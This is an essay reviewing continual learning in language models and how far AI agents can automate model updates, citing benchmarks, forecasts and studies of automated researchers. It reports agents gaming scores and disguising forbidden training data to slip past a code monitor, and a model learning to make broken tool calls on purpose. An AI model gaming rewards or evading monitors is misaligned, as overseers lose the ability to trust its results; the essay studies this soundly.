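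The cases also differ in who chooses the lesson. The model or its user writes the note, Cursor's staff decide how people's reactions are turned into a reward, and a company's researchers choose the tasks for a large update. A model that decides for itself what to write down comes closest to what Liu describes, although it still can't train itself on the result. The effects of a mistake differ too, since a bad note misleads one engineer until somebody deletes it, while a bad reward changes the model for everyone, as happened when Composer learned to make broken tool calls on purpose.

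Notes do not damage old abilities, because they do not change the weights, but they take up space in the context window. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for its current job. If it does ten jobs a day and writes a 1,000-token note after each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. After that, it has to condense the notes or search them for the relevant ones. A newer version of the model could inherit the notes and probably condense them better, so notes and updates can support each other. The notes would carry lessons from one release to the next, and the lessons that apply to everybody could be trained into the weights.

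Developers can measure whether a model keeps its notes in good order, and Hou and colleagues list several tests for this. OAKS changes the same facts repeatedly and measures how long a memory system takes to catch up. SkillLearnBench has an agent write reusable skills from its own experience on 20 tasks, and checks whether the skills improve or drift as the agent keeps rewriting them.

Some companies try to train lessons from a single workplace into a model's weights. Inc. Russia describes one such startup, Trajectory, whose platform connects to the software a customer works with, collects feedback and retrains an openly available model on it. Two customers, Harvey and Rogo, use it to teach models to analyse contracts and value businesses. The founders stress that people stay in control of the training. This is closer to on-the-job learning than one update for all users, but a separate model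 for each customer does not suit the largest AI companies because, as Lambert points out, economies of scale push them towards a few models for many users.

### Eight methods on four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes, by any means, from a rewritten prompt to new weights. This definition lets researchers compare methods they usually test separately.

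The paper distinguishes changes in space from changes in time. A change in space brings a new domain, such as finance after biology. In a change in time, the task stays the same while the world changes in one of three ways. Individual facts may change, so the model should replace one belief and leave the rest alone. A trend may shift slowly, so the model should keep the patterns that last and ignore the peculiarities of one year. Or an agent may alter its own surroundings, so its actions in one step affect the next. For a model that knows nothing of the numerical method, learning to program it is a change in space. A later paper that made the method accurate on equations that nearly repeat one another would be a change in time.

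In most of the experiments, a method learned several stages in order, and the researchers tested it on every stage after each one. Write R(i, k) for the accuracy on stage k after training on stage i, and R(0, k) for the accuracy of the original model. With K stages, the two main measures are

backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k), for k from 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k), for k from 2 to K

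Backward transfer measures how later training changed performance on earlier stages, and a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures whether earlier training helped with a stage before the model had trained on it. Suppose a company makes three updates, on the numerical method, tax rules and chemistry. Accuracy on the method is 70 per cent after its own update and 60 after all three, and accuracy on tax falls from 80 to 78. Backward transfer is the average of −10 and −2, or −6 points. If the first update had raised the tax score from 40 to 44, and the first two had lowered the chemistry score from 50 to 48, forward transfer would be the average of +4 and −2, or +1 point.

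The researchers used Qwen3-8B for the main comparison, with 500 training examples per stage. The table lists the eight methods and their results on two of the tests, which the following paragraphs explain.

| Method | What it changes | Changed facts, cleaned test | Company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites the system prompt | No clear gain | Worse on future years |
| ACE | Edits a written playbook of advice | No clear gain | Better on past years, worse on future ones |
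| SFT | Trains all weights on given answers | No clear gain | Near chance |
| SDFT | The same, but stays close to the previous version's answers | No clear gain | About 50% on past years, up to 62% on future ones |
| GRPO | Trains all weights by RL | From 0.17 to about 0.22 | Worse on past and future years |
| SDPO | Trains all weights on pairs of better and worse attempts | From 0.17 to 0.22 | Held up on future years |
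| Cartridges | Adds a compressed form of the training text | No clear gain | 55 to 58% on past and future years |
| In-place TTT | Adjusts some weights for each input, then resets them | No clear gain | 47% on average |

(SDPO here compares pairs of attempts, so these results don't bear directly on the self-distillation method of the same name that failed in *Denser ≠ Better*.)

For new domains, the model learned tool use, then finance, then biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent but lost nearly all of that gain once biology training began. ACE showed the same pattern, but milder. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above where they started. Scores for Cartridges and in-place TTT stayed flat or declined. The tests were small, with 50 questions on tool use, so a score of about 57 per cent could be off by 14 points in either direction. Chance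 probably doesn't explain a loss as large as GEPA's, but it could well explain the smaller differences between the methods.

The test of changed facts used four copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. At each stage, the researchers trained the model on 500 facts that had changed since the previous copy, then tested it on 50 changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same throughout. In the first results, SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, which suggested that the model was corrupting old knowledge while failing to learn the new. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 by the last stage, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The researchers called this kind of failure "catastrophic memorizing".

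An appendix to the paper largely removes the problem. Many of the supposed changes were only edits to formatting, list order or the way a name appeared. The scoring also gave an answer full marks if it shared enough words with the expected one, and no marks otherwise. After the researchers filtered out the cosmetic edits, rewrote the questions and gave partial credit, SDFT's score on unchanged facts stayed level and SDPO's drifted only slightly. But most methods had not learned the changed facts either. Only GRPO and SDPO improved on the original model, by about 0.05 at the last stage. The cleaned test therefore gives little reason to think that updating some facts destroys others, though these methods probably didn't update many facts.

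Even the failure to learn is hard to interpret. The paper lists the 500 training facts and the 50 test facts separately and does not make clear whether they overlap. If they don't, a model trained only on question-and-answer pairs about the training facts had no way to learn the test facts. GEPA had an advantage because its prompt-writing procedure was scored on the test questions about changed facts. The study also leaves out retrieval, the usual way to handle facts that change, although a model that could search Wikipedia would not need any of the eight methods to find the new answer.

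For the slow trend, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year's reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. RL did badly, plausibly because share prices are a very noisy reward. A sensible prediction often turns out wrong, and GRPO then trains the model away from it. SDFT did best, with accuracy on future years rising to about 62 per cent. But few future years remained by the end of the sequence, and each had only 50 test reports. Someone guessing at random would get at least 31 out of 50 right about once in 17 attempts, and the researchers tried eight methods, so SDFT's success may be partly luck.

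The last setting is the most like real use. An agent worked through chains of linked tasks in web applications, such as creating an email label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. A program checked the application after each step, and a chain succeeded only if every step had worked. The researchers tested only two kinds of learning here. The first, an ACE playbook, raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight model on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. The second was fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on successful attempts by larger models. This model had failed every chain of three or more steps before fine-tuning, but afterwards it completed 40 per cent of three-step chains, 20 per cent of five-step chains and 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains.

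These gains do not show that experience accumulates, although the paper takes them as a sign that it does. The researchers built the playbook from 25 to 30 chains and held none out for testing, so the agent may have had advice about the same tasks it was tested on. The fine-tuned model learned from other models' attempts before the test began, so this is ordinary training. Its success rate also falls with chain length about as fast as it would if the model learned nothing during the chain. A success rate of 40 per cent over three steps corresponds to about 74 per cent per step. At that rate the model would complete 22 per cent of five-step chains and 5 per cent of ten-step chains, close to the measured figures.

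A longer context window didn't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which has a window of a million tokens, was tested on the email application without any added training or playbook. It completed 47 per cent of single tasks, 7 per cent of three-step chains and none of the ten-step chains. DeepSeek-V3.2, with about an eighth of that window, did better on single tasks (70 per cent) and three-step chains (30 per cent), but also failed at the ten-step chains. The researchers suggest that models have difficulty using a long record, not storing it. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model from 2025, though, and newer models may handle long records much better.

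The paper concludes that no single method handles every kind of change. This holds for its own results, where the methods that did best on new domains were not the best at replacing facts, and RL helped with changed facts but did badly on share prices. But the paper tested one small model that trained for only about 16 steps per stage, and a large company could use several methods at once. It might keep changing facts in a searchable database, teach skills through RL, and record the details of each job in notes. Whether any one of these is "real" continual learning would then matter less than which kinds of change the combination still handles badly.

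### Forecasts and how they stand

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed several months later. Dario Amodei was more hopeful. He said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer collected these views in early 2026.

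The optimists could point to new designs from Google. Titans, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen model. The small network changes its own weights when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a model fast layers that change at once and slow ones that keep older knowledge. HOPE, a Google model built this way, beat standard designs on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights. Ali Behrouz, Nested Learning's lead author, doubted that his work was enough to solve continual learning. Liu thought it probably just made models forget a little less, and noted that people still had to prepare the training data. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that a solution was "three or four or five" big papers away.

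Douglas did not say what would count as satisfying. By the loosest definition, his forecast had come true before 2026 began. Cursor was using users' reactions to update its Tab model within hours in September 2025, and chatbots were keeping notes on their users. He presumably meant something more ambitious, such as a leading model that gets better at a job by doing it and keeps its other abilities.

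As of December 2026, the public evidence does not show that anyone has achieved continual learning. The gap of about five months between Claude Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff and its release suggests that Anthropic still trains new knowledge into its best model in batches. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no frontier model can learn by updating its weights during use. Cursor's Composer comes closest to being an exception, but its new knowledge comes mainly from training before it goes live. Small models still lost earlier facts in experiments O'Neill and colleagues published in 2026. None of this rules out an unpublished success at Anthropic or elsewhere, but Douglas was too optimistic, judging by what companies have disclosed.

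The other forecasts are harder to score. Amodei gave no date, so the lack of a solution by the end of 2026 doesn't prove him wrong. Patel's "next few years" are not over, though by August 2026 he was publishing predictions for an "era of continual learning". Lambert has suggested that the dispute may fade without a breakthrough, because larger systems with better memory could become indistinguishable in practice from systems that learn as people do.

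## Whether the process can run without people

Even if no model learns by itself while in use, AI agents could take over the work of updating models from staff, and they already do a good deal of it. How much more they can take over depends on whether they can both process and judge findings, and whether they can come up with ideas that aren't in their training data.

### Who does each step

Updating a model to use the numerical method involves seven steps. The table shows roughly how people and AI systems divided this work at the end of 2026. It combines the practices of several companies and research groups.

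| Step | What AI systems do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the finding | Search for new papers and summarise them | Choose which fields the update should cover |
| Judge it | Rerun the published code and check the results | Decide whether the finding matters and how far to trust it |
| Build tasks | Generate equations, write prompts, delete features from working programs | Choose the skill, try sample tasks, repair ambiguous ones |
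| Grade attempts | Run tests and apply rubrics | Write the criteria and settle questions of judgement |
| Train | Write and debug training code, produce examples, monitor the run | Set the goal, the budget and the limits |
| Test | Run benchmarks, play the part of users, look for cheating | Choose what to test and which results should block a release |
| Release | Check for regressions and watch for faults | Release the model, hold it back or withdraw it |

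AI systems have improved quickly at the work in the middle column. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. An agent could therefore probably download the mathematicians' code, rerun their timings and confirm that the method takes a third as long. Deciding whether the method deserves a place in the next update is a different kind of task.

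Automating some steps makes the others more important. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

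1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an update takes 50 working days, and AI does 40 days' worth of it ten times as fast. The update then takes 14 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the ten days of human decisions would remain, so the process could be at most five times as fast. To speed it up further, the company would have to automate those decisions too, or make fewer of them.

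### Repairing faults that have a score

The best evidence that AI agents can run the middle of the process comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train each of ten faults out of a small model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Public benchmarks already measure these faults, which include deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

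Four agents first surveyed the published research on a fault. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the result for the others to read. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on test questions, and a separate monitor read their code to enforce this.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

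(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that resists 40 per cent of jailbreaks before training and 70 per cent afterwards has made half the possible improvement, so it scores 0.5. The researchers combined the benchmark scores for each fault with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so a method could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

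For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held when another AI system tried to provoke the fault in conversation. Training against a single benchmark did not generalise this way, so the results depended heavily on the people who had chosen a varied set of benchmarks.

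For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The agents could also win easily on three of the seven faults, because no human idea for those both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

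Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference in 30 pairs of runs. But all the agents began by reading human research, so this result doesn't show that they could do without it. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on an approach that people published in 2023. The agents' strength was trying many variations of known ideas.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model train a stronger one, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best attempt used only about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to 65 per cent on a behavioural test of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's own alignment training, reached 72 per cent. This is the closest published example of one commercial model doing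 part of another's update. However, Sonnet 5 optimised its data for the same kind of test that measured the result, and people at Anthropic had already given the checkpoint some alignment training.

A monitor confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in some it disguised forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. None of the winning methods depended on cheating. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring itself.

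They also expect slower progress on faults that appear only after days of work. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour to test, but if each took a week, it would have to choose its experiments much more carefully.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of choice with the same Claude model in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and got a much worse result. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

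Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running costs, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' original authors graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Before the study, 9 of 11 specialist collaborators had wrongly predicted that errors would stop the agents at this stage. The agents also proposed hypotheses similar to the researchers' own first ideas.

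The agents had trouble deciding what their experiments meant. Each tested its most ambitious idea on a small or artificial dataset, got a discouraging result and abandoned the idea within ten hours. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a direction after five. Both finished with more than half of their running budget unused.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. They had a separate copy of the model review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have questioned the design of the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer might be useful as a source of reward if it can recognise good research. They can't tell whether this one could, because it was given only bad papers,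 which a reviewer that rejects everything would also have turned down.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own way of answering each question and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the result was not limited to one model. But both companies have since released stronger models, and the researchers plan to test some of them. The results date from mid-2026 and may already understate what the best agents can do.

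Comparing the two studies is still useful because both used Opus 4.8. The model searched well when people supplied a reliable score, but when it had to decide for itself whether an idea was worth pursuing, it gave up too early and polished what was left. This suggests that an agent could improve the training tasks for the numerical method once a specialist had built a good grader, but might wrongly drop the whole method after one disappointing test on a small system of equations.

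### What the companies report

Companies can observe their own research directly, but outsiders can check little of what they report. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Those models may overrate Claude's part. A constant bias would inflate both figures but would hardly explain such a steep rise, whereas a change in what counted as leading could.

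OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement describes a faster research team that people still direct. They set the priorities, and somebody had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

As Kirgis and colleagues note, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. They add that the 81-page system card did not mention this contribution, so it is hard to know which decisions Sol made.

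Models' judgement also appears to be improving. A gentic.news summary of Anthropic's essay describes a test in which models proposed the next step in research sessions. The best model's choice beat the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But good individual steps need not add up to a good project. The agents in the conference experiment took many sensible steps in directions they should have abandoned.

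### Byrnes's three claims

Better judgement might not be enough if language models can't acquire really new ideas. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that they can't, though he said this didn't imply that they are stupid or could never become superhuman. His argument contains three claims, which need to be treated separately because evidence for one may not support the others.

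Byrnes first argues that a model can use a network of concepts fluently only if those concepts are in its weights. In his view, a context window can supply facts but not understanding. He compares a model to a Stone Age man who is given a thousand engineering textbooks and asked for a cheaper laser scanner. Every sentence in the books uses words he would need other sentences to explain. A modern student could work through the books over several years, but her brain would change as she learned, whereas a model's weights stay fixed while it reads its context window.

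The second claim is a prediction about an experiment. Suppose a company removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a model's training text, then put several linear algebra textbooks in the trained model's context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that went beyond the books, or develop the subject further.

His reasoning is based on how a model calculates. It produces each token in a forward pass, a single calculation that runs through the network's layers in order, so information never moves back to a lower layer within a pass. Understanding an eigenvector (a direction that a matrix stretches without turning) requires first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. If the weights contain none of this, the first layers have to work out what a matrix is before later layers can use the idea, and the model may run out of layers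 before it reaches eigenvectors. It then starts again from the first layer for the next token.

Byrnes also doubts that training could teach a model to get round this. To imitate the moves of a game-playing program as it improves over a million rounds, a model would have to reproduce all the changes in the program's weights while its own weights stayed fixed. He thinks reinforcement learning would have the same problem.

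Byrnes's third claim is that a closed system, in which language models work without outside help, could not invent useful new concepts and then train them into its own weights. The argument about layers doesn't apply here, since the weights would change. He accepts that such a system would be a genuine learner and doubts only that it would work. This claim matters most for automatic updates, but he gave the least argument for it.

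None of the three claims applies to the numerical method. It is a new technique in an established subject, and a model that already knows linear algebra can follow the paper.

### The replies and his answers

The main reply to Byrnes was that a model can write while it thinks. One pass may be too short for a long chain of ideas, but the model can write down an intermediate conclusion and start the next pass from there. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to a million layers of sequential calculation. The commenter who made this point agreed that models of the time would fail the linear algebra experiment, but thought larger ones might pass it.

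Byrnes answered that the model's notes are only more text, and that if the model can't understand the textbooks' explanations of matrices in one pass, it won't understand its own any better. Another commenter pointed out that each written token carries little information from one pass to the next. If a model has about 130,000 tokens to choose from, one choice conveys at most 17 bits, far less than the internal state that produced it. The later layers of a new pass can also use what those same layers computed for earlier tokens, but the first layers can't use those results.

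The first commenter then suggested that reinforcement learning could select for better notes. A model might learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, invent analogies to things it already knew, and notice when a passage had not helped. Byrnes did not reply directly to this suggestion. His general view that no training method can teach a fixed model to keep learning would rule it out, but that view is the point in dispute. Nobody has shown that it is impossible to write text that would let a fixed model keep learning, and textbooks written for people may be far from the best text for a language model.

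The same commenter also questioned how many new concepts AI research needs, since statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed ideas and many improvements may come from combining them. Byrnes didn't answer this either. It may be the most important reply for an update, because if the commenter is right, Byrnes's first two claims could be true and the research could still be automated. The automated researchers that repaired alignment faults are an example, since most of their successful methods were variations on published ones.

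On the closed system, a commenter cited a recent success in automated mathematics. Byrnes objected that it relied on Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof, whereas people developed mathematics for centuries without such a checker. He then dropped that argument and said that time would tell.

### Experiments since then

No published study appears to have run the linear algebra experiment that Byrnes proposed. In the closest study, *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can go beyond what it learned from primary school material. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages to remove what American children learn after Grade 5, at about age eleven. They trained a model with 5 billion weights on the remaining 88 billion tokens, and a second model of the same size on the unfiltered pages. When asked about Schrödinger's cat,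 the model trained on the filtered pages replied that it was "a cat with two faces".

The researchers then tried to extend the restricted model's mathematical abilities. Putting three worked examples of each kind of problem in its context window helped a little with primary school problems but not with harder ones. Written explanations had no effect. Enlarging the model from 0.6 billion to 5 billion weights helped with problems just beyond Grade 5, but Grade 8 scores stayed near the bottom.

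Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The model improved clearly within the primary school curriculum but only slightly beyond it, and training on harder problems helped no more than training on easy ones. The unrestricted model gained much more from the same training. This agrees with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning does little when a model has hardly any successful attempts to reinforce.

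The result favours Byrnes's first claim but doesn't settle it. The model was small, and small models are usually worse at learning from context. It also had only three worked examples, which are a poor substitute for several textbooks, and no special training in taking notes. Li and colleagues did not test whether further training on secondary school texts, which a company would try first, would teach the missing mathematics. The experiment supports the usual order of an update, in which new text comes before practice. A better test may be to give a textbook on a later science to talkie, a larger model that another group trained only on English text from before 1931.

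Some evidence points the other way. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports that small transformers learned to work out unfamiliar algebra from their context. The problems used groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as adding hours on a clock face. Each symbol's meaning changed from one sequence to the next, so the models could not store the meanings in their weights and had to infer them from the examples. They could do this even for groups that had not appeared in training.

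The main model had only four layers, so a short forward pass can do more than one might expect. But the researchers had trained it on a very large number of problems of this one type. That training taught it how to learn groups, while a model reading about linear algebra for the first time would have to build many different ideas on one another. The experiment gives some support to the view that training can teach a model to use its context better, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can learn a whole new field from its context.

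The strongest recent evidence on closed systems also comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean. It warned that the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. A company could use this material in a loop where the model writes proofs, Lean rejects the faulty ones, and the next version trains on the rest. The loop would run without people as long as new proofs kept making the model better at proving things.

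A correct proof can still be unimportant, and it may use only concepts that mathematicians already had. The manuscripts therefore do not refute Byrnes's third claim, but they make it less relevant to fields where a program can check the result, such as numerical methods. Kirgis and colleagues list AlphaEvolve among earlier work. In that system, language models propose programs, automatic tests select the best, and the models build on those. Such a system might have found the method before the mathematicians did.

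### Whether the gains compound

If AI systems speed up the research that improves them, each version could make the next one arrive sooner. That alone would not keep progress accelerating, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how strong the feedback would have to be to overcome this.

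They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. The calculation uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress keeps accelerating, without more people or chips, if

a + b × c > 1

In the sum a + bc, a is the effect of efficiency on the pace of further improvements, b is the effect of the models' capabilities on that pace, and c is the effect of efficiency on those capabilities. Suppose a is 0.4, b is 1 and c is 0.5. The sum is then 0.9, so raising efficiency by 1 per cent speeds up new improvements by only 0.9 per cent, and growth gradually slows. If models became more useful to researchers and b rose to 1.4, the sum would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

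To apply this to real models, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculated that AI could sustain the acceleration on its own only if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that multiplies productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 at the 15 per cent rate. By this estimate, AI already speeds up research considerably, but not yet enough to sustain the acceleration. The researchers also think the effect has been growing.

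The gap between 9 and 15 per cent may not hold, because the threshold depends on how much progress a given amount of research has produced. Two estimates cited in the paper put annual efficiency growth at 3.5 times and 10 times, and on a logarithmic scale the second is 1.8 times the first. If everything else stayed the same, replacing one estimate with the other could lower the threshold to about 8 per cent or raise it to nearly 30. The paper is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for deciding whether they have crossed the threshold.

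Acceleration could also be real but brief. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Even if it needed no computing at all, the first would still use 50, so overall efficiency can at most double until someone improves the first process. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, especially in work that is easy to check.

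The computing needed for experiments is another limit. By one estimate, 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. A thousand automated researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Higher revenue can pay for more chips, which creates a second, slower feedback loop through the economy.

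Progress might also speed up only in narrow abilities. Models could become very good at making training more efficient, because that task can be scored automatically, but improve much more slowly at advising engineers about bridges. The two studies of AI agents suggest this kind of division.

Evidence from Anthropic is mixed. The company says it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, while METR found a probable doubling on well-specified tasks. The two findings may not conflict, since they may measure different kinds of progress or compare different periods. Neither would show that each gain helps produce the next, because a company can speed up by buying more chips, without help from its models.

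OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement based on what the company thinks the model could contribute to research. The rating doesn't measure how much faster the next update will be, so it doesn't show whether the process can run without people.

### The daily updates of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a much faster process than any company has disclosed. In January 2027, a fictional company is training a model called Agent-2 continuously. Its weights change every day, and each version trains on data from the previous day's version. The company uses thousands of copies to do AI research.

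Most parts of the process already exist separately. Companies train new versions on earlier models' attempts at tasks, and Cursor has replaced its model more often than the company in the scenario does. But Cursor's live training depends on programmers' reactions in every cycle.

No company is known to retrain its best model every day, although one could be testing faster methods internally. If a company had to repeat its full safety tests on every checkpoint, testing would probably become the slowest step in a daily cycle.

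The scenario's daily updates are also not fully automatic. The company spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves doing long tasks, because the model's own output isn't enough. Training only on a predecessor's attempts wouldn't be enough to teach a model what is in the mathematicians' paper either. An agent would first have to find the paper, and the company or another model would have to decide that it was worth learning.
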